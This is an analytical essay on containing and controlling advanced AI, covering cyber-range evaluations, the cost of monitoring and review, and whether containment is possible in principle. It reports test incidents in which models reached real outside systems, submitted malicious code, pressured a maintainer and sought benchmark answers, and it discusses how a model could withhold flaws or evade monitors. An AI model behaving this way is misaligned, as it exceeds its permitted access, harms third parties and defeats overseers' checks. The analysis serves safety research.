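EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. AISI considers the results consistent with the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gives both Astra models.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not show what the models would do in public use. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there were no human or AI defenders to notice an attack and respond. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. But Zorz notes that a larger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could have improved the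 results.

The setup error was in the range itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. The evidence that the models differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that this network is within their reach.

The absence of defenders is a more serious reservation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, scores GPT-6 Astra at 52 per cent for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51 per cent. If that fairly measures how well they avoid detection, the newer model was much better at breaking in but hardly any better at going unnoticed, and it might have done considerably worse on a monitored network. Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Its targets may have been harder than AISI's, or the setup error may explain the different results.

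The test shows that barriers of this quality could not keep out either Astra model when nobody was there to respond, but it did not cover the same barriers with a competent team behind them. Zero Energy is also only indirect evidence about breaking out of an enclosure built for an AI, because it tests breaking into a company's network, although the two tasks use many of the same skills.

### Why the change was so abrupt

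A steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden change in results if the task has many steps. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, had 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and cannot retry, it completes all 32 in about 3 per cent of its runs (0.9^32). With a 99 per cent success rate at each step, it completes them all in about 72 per cent of its runs.

Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation. Average success on individual exercises rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws. Those gains are moderate, but success on Zero Energy rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

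Progress on The Last Ones looked more gradual. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, *Claude Mythos Preview*, an Anthropic model, completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, but a company watching those results would have seen some successes before they became routine.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run. A company that had planned to stop once a model succeeded in one run out of ten would have had no intermediate result at which to stop. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) takes its title from the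 size of the jump.

A steep rise in risk makes the capability limit easier to agree on but also easier to overshoot. Developers release models one at a time, so the first model above the limit may be well above it, even though people expect to approach the limit gradually.

Developers can get earlier warning by testing individual steps and recording how far failed attempts got, since those measures can rise while the overall success rate is still zero. They can also stop short of the estimated limit by at least the largest jump in capability so far between one model and the next. They would then give up some capability they could have controlled, and the next jump may still be larger than any before it.

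### Two tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer.

The other incident happened during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, in which several models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the models gained internet access and reached the systems of other organisations. One was Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models and data. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Axios reports that the aim was to get the answers to a benchmark test. Pachocki notes that the models kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but went against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

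Neither incident shows that the model was above the containment limit. A model is above that limit only if no available set of safeguards would contain it, and in both cases the testers had switched off some of their safeguards. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. Better containment would probably have stopped many of them.

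The incidents show why the limit is hard to find by experiment. Testers remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, so a capability test is a deployment setting with unusually high residual risk. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated from tests of its own models, the cyber safeguards were off and a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly offline simulation to the open internet. A laboratory has to contain a new model before it knows how capable the model is, and therefore how strong the containment has to be.

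### AI on the defenders' side

Builders can use better AI too. If they have a model search an enclosure for flaws before putting a copy of the same model inside, they can repair many of the flaws the copy would have found. In the example with 20 flaws, the builders' skill would then rise along with the agent's.

Defenders are already benefiting in this way. NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says AI enables people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne on technology companies that fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and on the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, who patched more than a thousand in one month. Pachocki considers the need to defend against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train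 much smarter models quickly, but warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Attackers are benefiting as well. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. By late November, the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), though none exploited a new weakness. A hospital with hundreds of old computers may take years to repair known weaknesses. An AI company containing its own model is better placed because it controls the whole enclosure and can rebuild it from scratch. The national figures may therefore make the prospects for containment look worse than they are.

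The harder problem is whether people can trust the defending AI. In 2016, Barrett and Baum listed "AI enforcement", in which some AIs stop others from gaining a decisive advantage, as a form of containment. They noted that it works only if the enforcing AIs are both able and motivated to stop the others. It's hard to get both. People may have good reason to trust a weaker model, but it can miss what a stronger one does. If the defender is as strong as the AI it has to stop, people have the same doubts about the aims of both.

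Defensive work requires less trust in a model when people can check the results. Engineers can test whether a flaw the model reports is real, but not whether it reported every flaw it found. A model with bad aims could report 19 flaws and leave the twentieth for a copy of itself to use. Monitoring has the same weakness, because people can investigate an alarm but have nothing to investigate when a monitor doesn't raise one.

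Adding layers of defence helps only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) raise this question about combining safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Suppose a barrier and an AI monitor each fail in 1 case in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 case in 10,000. If one in ten of the barrier's failures has a cause that also disables the monitor, both fail in roughly 1 case in 900. If all their failures have the same causes, the second layer adds no protection.

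Shared causes of failure are a particular concern when a model monitors copies of itself or its close relatives. Anthropic's scan, in which Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude, found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity. That is some evidence that Claude will report misbehaviour by Claude, but weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has spotted yet. A monitor from another developer should help, although models trained on similar data by similar methods may share some blind spots.

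AI-assisted defence can raise the containment limit, but how much depends on how capable the strongest AI defender is that people have good reason to trust. If a developer's most capable models improve faster than its most capable trusted models, the defenders will still fall behind.

### Is containment impossible in principle?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that better defences cannot solve the problem, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will cause harm. Their proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof then goes as follows:

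1. Assume that there is a procedure, Harm, which always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program will harm people when it runs on a given input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no harm. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out a harmful action.
3. HaltHarm causes harm if T stops on I, and causes no harm if T runs forever.
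4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run. They define containment as a strategy that blocks the system whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would need Harm, a procedure that decides whether running a given program would harm people. No such procedure can work for every program, so they conclude that no general containment strategy exists.

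*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' appeal to Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox replies that containment also depends on how a program computes its output. For example, two programs may give identical answers, but one of them may briefly write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem does not cover such differences, so Fox suspects that containment is undecidable but considers the question open. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof from the halting problem does not use Rice's theorem, however, and it still holds for harm as they define it.

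Even so, people may still be able to contain a particular system in a particular setting, because the proof rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues used as an illustration, is a good example. One version of the problem is to find the longest time a program of a given size can run before it stops, on a simple theoretical computer called a Turing machine. No general procedure can do this for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 machines with five internal states remained unsettled. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled all 181,385,789 five-state machines that needed to be examined. Thirteen required individual proofs, and a proof-checking program verified the whole result. Of the machines that stop, the longest-running takes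 47,176,870 steps.

Such problems also get harder quickly as the machines grow. Blanchard and colleagues believe that some six-state machines pose difficult mathematical problems, and at 748 states the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the busy beaver value at all. An AI system is far larger than any of these machines, so nobody should expect to prove everything about its behaviour. But engineers can choose a design that makes the important properties easier to establish, instead of having to contain an arbitrary program.

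*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) draws this lesson from the same kind of impossibility result. It proposes building guarantees into a system's architecture, including one that the system always stops after a finite number of steps, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards. If engineers know the maximum number of steps, they can in principle run the system to the end in isolation and see what it produces. The output could still be harmful, and the test is informative only if the system receives the same input as it would in real use.

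Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change could not be restricted this way, because its input would be the state of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could prove such a system harmless, but a weaker reason to doubt that engineers could verify a small barrier around it, such as one that blocks every connection except a single text channel. People would still have to judge the text that came through.

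The proof also cannot help locate a limit on capability, because it doesn't depend on how capable a system is. An ordinary phone can run HaltHarm too, leaving aside its finite memory. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use phones every day without a formal guarantee of safety, confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to be the system's skill, speed or opacity, which the theorem does not measure.

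Finally, control requires only that the risk stay within tolerance, whereas the proof concerns a procedure that never allows a harmful action or blocks a harmless one. A company can use a check that blocks every action it cannot verify as safe. Such a check will block some harmless actions, so it does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, but no theorem rules it out. However, the harder a system's actions are to verify, the more of its useful work the check will block.

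## When control costs more than the work is worth

A company runs an AI system for the value of its work, and safeguards use up some of that value. Suppose a coding agent saves a company's engineers 40 hours a week, but its safeguards take 45 hours of their time. The agent is under control, but the company would be better off without it. In the terms used earlier, the agent is below the containment limit but above the cost limit.

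### What safeguards cost

Extra computing is the easiest cost to calculate. If a second model reads everything the coding agent does, the company pays for both. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000 a day. A monitor that costs a tenth as much to run as the agents it watches would add $240 a day for the median researcher, which might buy an hour or two of a well-paid engineer's time. Automatic monitoring is therefore often much cheaper than having people do the same work.

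Delay does more harm in some jobs than in others. If the agent needs approval for a step at two in the morning and the engineer arrives at nine, the work waits seven hours. That hardly matters for a routine clean-up of old code, but it matters a great deal if the agent is repairing a fault that has taken down the company's website.

Reviewers read the agent's work before the company relies on it, and they investigate whenever a monitor raises an alarm, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Both tasks take more time as the agent does more work. Designing an enclosure, however, may take about the same effort for one copy of the agent as for a thousand.

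When a company withholds a permission from an agent, it loses the work the agent would have done with it. This loss tends to grow with the agent's capability. A company loses almost nothing by forbidding a mediocre agent to release software to customers, since no sensible company would allow that anyway, but forbidding an excellent agent to do so could delay every new product by weeks.

The company may also have to choose a less efficient model that people can understand better. A model that reasons in long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", might reach the same answers with less computing than one that reasons in words, but overseers could not read its reasoning directly. If the company insists on written reasoning, it may have to pay for more computing or accept a weaker model. Unlike most other safeguards, this one is hard to add later, because the company has to choose the design before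 training the model.

### The review bottleneck

Suppose a task would take a person ten hours. An AI that works ten times as fast needs one hour, and an engineer then spends two hours reviewing the result. The whole job takes three hours, so the company gets it done only 3.3 times as fast.

In general, if the AI works *s* times as fast as a person and review takes a fraction *r* of the time the person would have needed for the task, then

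overall speed-up = 1 / (1/s + r).

As *s* grows, 1/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/r, but never exceeds it.

| Review time as a share of the person's time | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to describe how the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on whether AI can improve itself, applies the law to AI research, where training runs take months and data centres take years to build.

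A more capable system may do work that is harder to understand, in which case *r* rises with *s*. If a company replaces a system that is 10 times as fast as a person with one that is 100 times as fast, and review time rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the company's overall speed-up falls from 3.3 to about 2.

A smaller rise in review time can also cancel the benefit. When an AI goes from 10 to 100 times a person's speed, the time it takes to do the work falls from 10 per cent of the person's time to 1 per cent, a saving of 9 percentage points. If review time rises from 20 per cent of the person's time to more than 29 per cent, the company loses more than it gained. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only 10 points. So the faster the AI already is, the less a further increase in speed can make up for any extra difficulty in checking its work.

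The formula assumes that the engineer waits while the AI works. An engineer who runs several agents at once can review one agent's work while the others continue. If there is always something ready to review, only review time limits the engineer's output, and the engineer gets through 1/*r* times as much work however fast the agents are. With *r* at 20 per cent, that is five times as much.

Besides speed, a company may use a stronger system because it can do work that no person there could do. There is then no human working time to compare with, so the company would have to compare the value of the result with the effort of checking it. A cure for a disease, for example, could justify years of checking.

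Some review would take place even without AI, since many companies have a second engineer check every change a colleague makes. If that ordinary review takes a fraction *q* of the time needed to do the work, then a task takes a person 1 + q in total, and the speed-up from using AI becomes (1 + q) / (1/s + r). Only the extra review, r − q, can count as control overhead, and some of that may be needed because the AI makes more honest mistakes than a colleague would. Control overhead is therefore hard to find in the available statistics, most of which record how much people are involved but not why.

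### A hundred people to answer the alarms

Reviewers can save time by looking only at what a monitor flags. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, a monitor flags 1 per cent of them, and a person needs five minutes to investigate each one. The 10,000 alarms then take about 833 hours to investigate each day, which is enough work for about 104 people working eight hours each. If the agents run every day of the year and each reviewer works 1,700 hours a year, the company has to employ about 179 reviewers.

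Almost all of those alarms may be false. If one action in a million is harmful and the monitor catches it, one of the day's 10,000 alarms is real. A reviewer who investigates 96 alarms a day would see a real one two or three times a year. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare, so the company may pay for 104 reviewers and still not get careful review.

The company could make the monitor less sensitive. If the monitor flagged only 0.1 per cent of actions, about ten people could handle the alarms. But if it then caught 70 per cent of harmful actions instead of 95 per cent, it would miss six times as many. The company can reduce its staff this way only if it can tolerate the added risk, so a low tolerance for risk makes control more expensive.

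Whether a staff of 104 is too large depends on how much work it makes possible. Spread over a million actions, 50,000 minutes of investigating alarms comes to 3 seconds per action. If an average action saves a person one minute, the investigations use up 5 per cent of the saving, which most companies would gladly accept. The investigations would take more time than the agents save if the average saving were only two seconds.

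Alarms also interrupt the agents. If the monitor has an independent 1 per cent chance of flagging each action, a job of 100 actions has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without an alarm (0.99^100), and a job of 500 actions has less than a 1 per cent chance. An agent that has to stop at each alarm will rarely finish a long overnight job unless somebody is on duty. The longer the jobs an agent can do by itself, the more the company loses when the agent has to stop and wait.

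### What trials and company figures have measured

The testing organisation METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI saves skilled people time, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

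The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

The researchers labelled recordings of the developers' screens and found that, with AI allowed, developers spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4 per cent waiting for it. By a rough calculation, this does not explain the whole slowdown. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI allowed, and removing 13 per cent of that time leaves about 1.04, so even without any reviewing or waiting the developers would have been no faster than without AI. Becker and colleagues found evidence for several other causes. The projects were large and complicated, the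 developers already knew them very well, and the AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions.

The developers in the trial reviewed the AI's code because it was often wrong, and nobody asked them to look for deliberate sabotage. A review that assumed bad aims would presumably have taken more than the 9 per cent of their time they spent. Their mistaken estimates are still relevant to control, because staff who are asked whether safeguards are slowing them down may get even the direction of the effect wrong.

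The slowdown probably no longer holds. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

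METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have been among the largest time savings in the study. Others refused to take part at all, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once could not reliably say how long each task took. By November, METR was reporting that the problem went beyond this experiment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

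OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users. Udinmwen quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

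These measurements of capability don't directly measure safeguards, but with an assumption about what happens when an agent fails, they help show how much time a company can spend on review before the agent stops saving time. Suppose a person reviews every result and redoes each failed task from the beginning. As a share of the time a person would need for the task, the average time is then 1/*s* + *r* + (1 − *a*), where *s* is the agent's speed relative to a person's, *r* is the review time, and *a* is the probability that the agent succeeds. The table applies this formula to OpenAI's success rates, using invented review times and an invented agent speed of 100 times a person's.

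| Tasks | Completed unaided | Speed-up if review takes 20 per cent | Speed-up if review takes 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 1.3 | 0.95 |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 1.04 | 0.8 |
| Two to four hours, March | 23% | 1.02 | 0.8 |

A value below 1 means the company would finish sooner without the agent. With quick review, the agent was barely worth using on two-to-four-hour tasks in March and clearly worth using by October. With slow review, it was still not worth using in October. The real benefit is probably larger, because people can often use part of a failed attempt and choose tasks they expect the agent to complete.

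By the same formula, greater capability can make up for longer review. The success rate on these tasks rose by 23 percentage points in seven months. To cancel that gain, review time would have had to rise by 23 per cent of a person's working time. A stronger system therefore helps less only when review time grows faster than its success rate. A success rate near 100 per cent has little room to improve further.

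According to Google DeepMind figures reported by Huxiu, AI produced 91.3 per cent of the code changes inside the company as of September 2026. But only 11.9 per cent of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1 per cent needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts.

The 88 per cent, too, measures ordinary involvement rather than the effort spent on control. An engineer who gives an agent a fourth instruction because the first three were vague is not guarding against anything. The figure also does not show how much time people spent, because it groups a change that took four short instructions with one that somebody largely rewrote. The autonomous 11.9 per cent does not show how often the company did without safeguards, since a person could give one instruction and then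 review the result for a day.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated some parts. A human review bottleneck could explain this, but so could slow training runs or a shortage of computing power. A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI made the models better without making the whole process much faster.

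We lack a comparison of the same work with and without the safeguards. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks, which may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up as the research accelerates. They propose tracking other measures, including how researchers spend their time. If a company separately recorded the hours its staff spent correcting agents' mistakes and the hours they spent guarding against misconduct, outsiders could begin to estimate control overhead.

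### The safety tax

The extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one of the same ability is often called the "safety tax". It includes control overhead and costs that arise before anyone uses the system, such as safety training and tests. A developer can avoid it by skipping the precautions.

Competition can make a safety tax unaffordable for a company even when the tax is well worth paying. Suppose a system does work worth 100 and adequate safeguards cost 40, leaving 60, which is far better than having no system. If a rival sells an equally capable system with safeguards that cost 10, the rival can offer customers a better price and faster service. The careful company then has to lower its price, lose customers or cut its safeguards. In terms of the cost limit, competition has reduced the value of the system's work, although neither the system nor its safeguards has changed.

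The strength of this pressure depends on who would be harmed. Customers have good reason to pay extra for a safer agent if the agent might delete their own database. They have much less reason to pay when the harm would fall mainly on other people, as in an attack on strangers' computers, and competition then works against the safeguards.

A company with a lead over its rivals can choose a legible design that needs more computing and still stay ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available to each company, including the effect of more efficient methods, doubles every six months. A legible design that needs twice as much computing for the same capability then sets a company back six months. With a lead of *L* months, the company can multiply its computing needs by up to 2^(L/6) before it loses the lead. The roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* considers leads of one to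 twelve months. At the assumed doubling rate, a one-month lead allows a design that needs 12 per cent more computing, and a twelve-month lead allows one that needs four times as much.

If every company bears the same safety tax, none of them falls behind because of it. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, therefore argues that the length of a slowdown in AI development matters less than how much useful safety work it allows and how large a safety tax companies can bear during it. Five years with a high tax might reduce the risk more than ten years with none. For example, companies could agree to ban neuralese, verify that everyone complies, and use more computing to reach the same capability with readable reasoning.

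A project that secretly ignores such an agreement keeps the efficiency that others give up. If readable reasoning requires four times the computing, a secret project could match a compliant company with a quarter of its computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. A company with 10 per cent would have 20 times as much, so if their methods were otherwise equally good, readable reasoning could require up to 20 times the computing before the secret project drew level. On that estimate, an agreement could sustain controls that require much more extra computing than any company's lead would allow. But the AI Futures Project also thinks an international slowdown has about an even chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that happens, each company will again be limited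 to the controls its lead allows.

People in the industry have asked for something similar. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research, its chief scientist, Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. A company would have less need for rules that bind its competitors if it could take any precaution it wanted without falling behind them.

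### Will control become cheaper?

One objection to a cost limit is that control will get cheaper as researchers build monitors that raise fewer false alarms and AI takes over most of the reviewing. If costs fall quickly enough, a system that is too expensive to control this year may be cheap to control next year, and the cost limit would move up towards the containment limit.

The arithmetic supports the objection up to a point. Suppose an AI reviewer checks all the work and passes only a fraction *f* of it on to people. If the AI reviewer takes a fraction *m* of the time a person would have needed for the task, the overall speed-up is

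1 / (1/s + m + f × r).

In the harder case described earlier, the AI is 100 times as fast as a person, and human review takes 50 per cent of the time a person would need to do the task. Adding an AI reviewer that takes 1 per cent of that task time and passes one result in ten to a human would raise the speed-up from about 2 to about 14. Automation could also reduce the number of people needed to handle false alarms. If a second monitor dismissed 95 per cent of the 10,000 daily alarms, five or six people could handle the rest, compared with 104 for all of them.

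Companies are already making savings of this kind. Anthropic used Claude to review its test transcripts, which spared people decades of reading. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates 75 per cent of Google's new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and human developers then review it. Agents and developers together completed one complicated code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. If that time includes review, review took at most a sixth as long as the whole job would have taken before. But migrations suit this kind of work because the new code should usually do what the old code did, and tests can check much of that.

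Another of Google's projects still needed human judgement despite extensive testing. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, had the model look for ways to speed up a large program during an unattended 11-hour run. The program had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, but human reviewers still rejected four of the model's optimisations and released two. The two released optimisations cut the time for one operation by about 40 per cent in long sessions and made the program load 21 per cent faster. The reviewers were checking for quality, but the result shows that human review can change most of what a company accepts, even in a thoroughly tested program.

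Outside programming, checking may be harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes a "validation bottleneck" in science and calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders. An AI can propose a thousand new materials in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make and test them. Most of that work would be necessary even if everyone trusted the AI completely, so it isn't control overhead. But it limits how much a stronger system adds, and therefore how much control overhead is worthwhile.

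Automated review also saves less when people cannot trust the reviewer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, one of them harmful, and an AI reviewer deliberately approves the harmful one. If people check a random tenth of the changes the reviewer approves, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the harmful change. To raise that to 90 per cent, they would have to check nine tenths of the changes, and the saving would almost disappear. Random checks work much better against frequent misconduct. If there were 20 harmful changes, a random tenth would include at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time, and the company could then stop the agent and investigate.

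Research can therefore make it much cheaper to catch failures that are common or that a test can detect, and the cost limit will rise for jobs where these are the main danger. The saving is less certain where a single hidden act could cause unacceptable harm, because a company has to keep paying for human review until it has good reason to trust an automated reviewer.

Costs can also rise as models change. Reading a model's written reasoning has been a fairly cheap way to watch for misconduct, since the model produces the text anyway. But Pachocki warns that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, so developers may soon have to spend more to learn as much about their models as they do now. They could train models to keep their reasoning readable and accept the loss of efficiency, or pay for research into monitors that read a model's internal activity. Either option would use up part of the money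 saved on review.

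## Which limit is reached first

The cost limit is never higher than the containment limit, so a company moving to stronger systems stops for one of two reasons. If containment fails while the system is still worth the cost of its safeguards, the two limits are the same. If the safeguards still work but are no longer worth their cost, the company reaches the cost limit first.

### One example, three answers

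In this invented example, a company can choose among systems at seven capability levels. The value of the work it accepts starts at 100 and doubles with each level, while control overhead starts at 10 and triples. With the company's present safeguards, residual risk starts at one in a million a year and rises tenfold with each level. The company tolerates a risk of at most one in a thousand a year. The last column gives the risk if researchers make the safeguards a thousand times more effective at the same cost.

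| Level | Value of work | Control overhead | Net useful work | Risk, present safeguards | Risk, better safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 170 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 400 | 90 | 310 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 800 | 270 | 530 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 | 1,600 | 810 | 790 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
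| 6 | 3,200 | 2,430 | 770 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 6,400 | 7,290 | −890 | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

With the present safeguards, the company has to stop at level 4, where the risk just meets its tolerance. A level-5 system would do more net useful work, but its risk would be ten times that tolerance. Both limits are at level 4, and the company would have to stop there even if the safeguards were free.

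The better safeguards bring every level in the table within tolerance, so the containment limit rises to level 7. At that level, however, the overhead of controlling the system exceeds the value of its work by 890. Level 6 is the highest level worth more than having no AI. Level 5 is the highest worth more than the next weaker system, because moving from level 5 to level 6 adds 1,600 to the value of the work but 1,620 to the overhead.

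Each of the three answers applies to a different decision. A regulator who has to protect the public, and doesn't mind whether the company makes money, could allow level 7. A company whose only supplier offers a level-6 system should take it, since the alternative is having no system. A company that can pick any level should pick level 5.

### How the answers move

The containment limit depends on the tolerance. If the risk at level 1 is R₁ and it multiplies by *k* with each level, the highest level within a tolerance T is

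1 + log(T / R₁) / log(*k*), rounded down.

With the present safeguards, this gives a limit of 1 + log(1,000) / log(10) = 4. A company that tolerated only one in 10,000 would have to stop at level 3. With the better safeguards, the company could tighten its tolerance a hundredfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and still use the level-5 system that suits it best. It would reach the containment limit first only if its tolerance were stricter than one in 100,000.

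Better safeguards raise the limit less if risk rises more steeply. If risk rose a hundredfold with each level, the present safeguards would be enough up to level 2, and safeguards a thousand times more effective would raise the limit only to level 4.

The other two answers depend on how fast overhead grows compared with value. The next table uses the same starting figures, extends the pattern beyond level 7 and leaves out risk.

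| Overhead multiplies with each level by | Last level worth more than the next weaker system | Last level worth more than no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No last level | No last level |
| 2.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

If overhead doubles at each level, as value does, a stronger system is always worth more and there is no cost limit. In the original case, where overhead triples, halving it at every level would raise both answers by two levels. Slowing its growth from a factor of 3 to 2.5 per level would raise them by five. Over many levels, a company therefore gains more from safeguards whose cost grows slowly than from a one-off saving. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds something similar in a model of competing developers, where the effect of cheaper inputs on safety depends on whether performance or safety improves faster with extra computing power.

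### Are the two limits really one?

So far the safeguards at each level have been fixed, but a real company can usually buy more. Suppose each doubling of the overhead cuts the risk tenfold. Bringing level 5 within tolerance would then take one doubling, from 810 to 1,620, for work worth 1,600. Level 6 would take two doublings, to 9,720, for work worth 3,200. Enough doublings would contain a system at any level, so the company still stops at level 4, but because of cost rather than a containment limit.

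The two limits may be the same. According to this argument, people with unlimited money could check everything a system does, so "containment has failed" only means that adequate safeguards are infinitely expensive.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a formula that fits this view. They set the cost of checking a task at

c = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is the time until the real outcome becomes known, and *S* is the reviewer's stock of relevant experience. People can afford the check if *c* is below the most that anyone would pay for it. Catalini and colleagues distinguish checks that are "economically prohibitive" from those that are "structurally impossible", but in the formula both are simply costs above the budget. An impossible check is one for which *S* is zero or *t* has no end.

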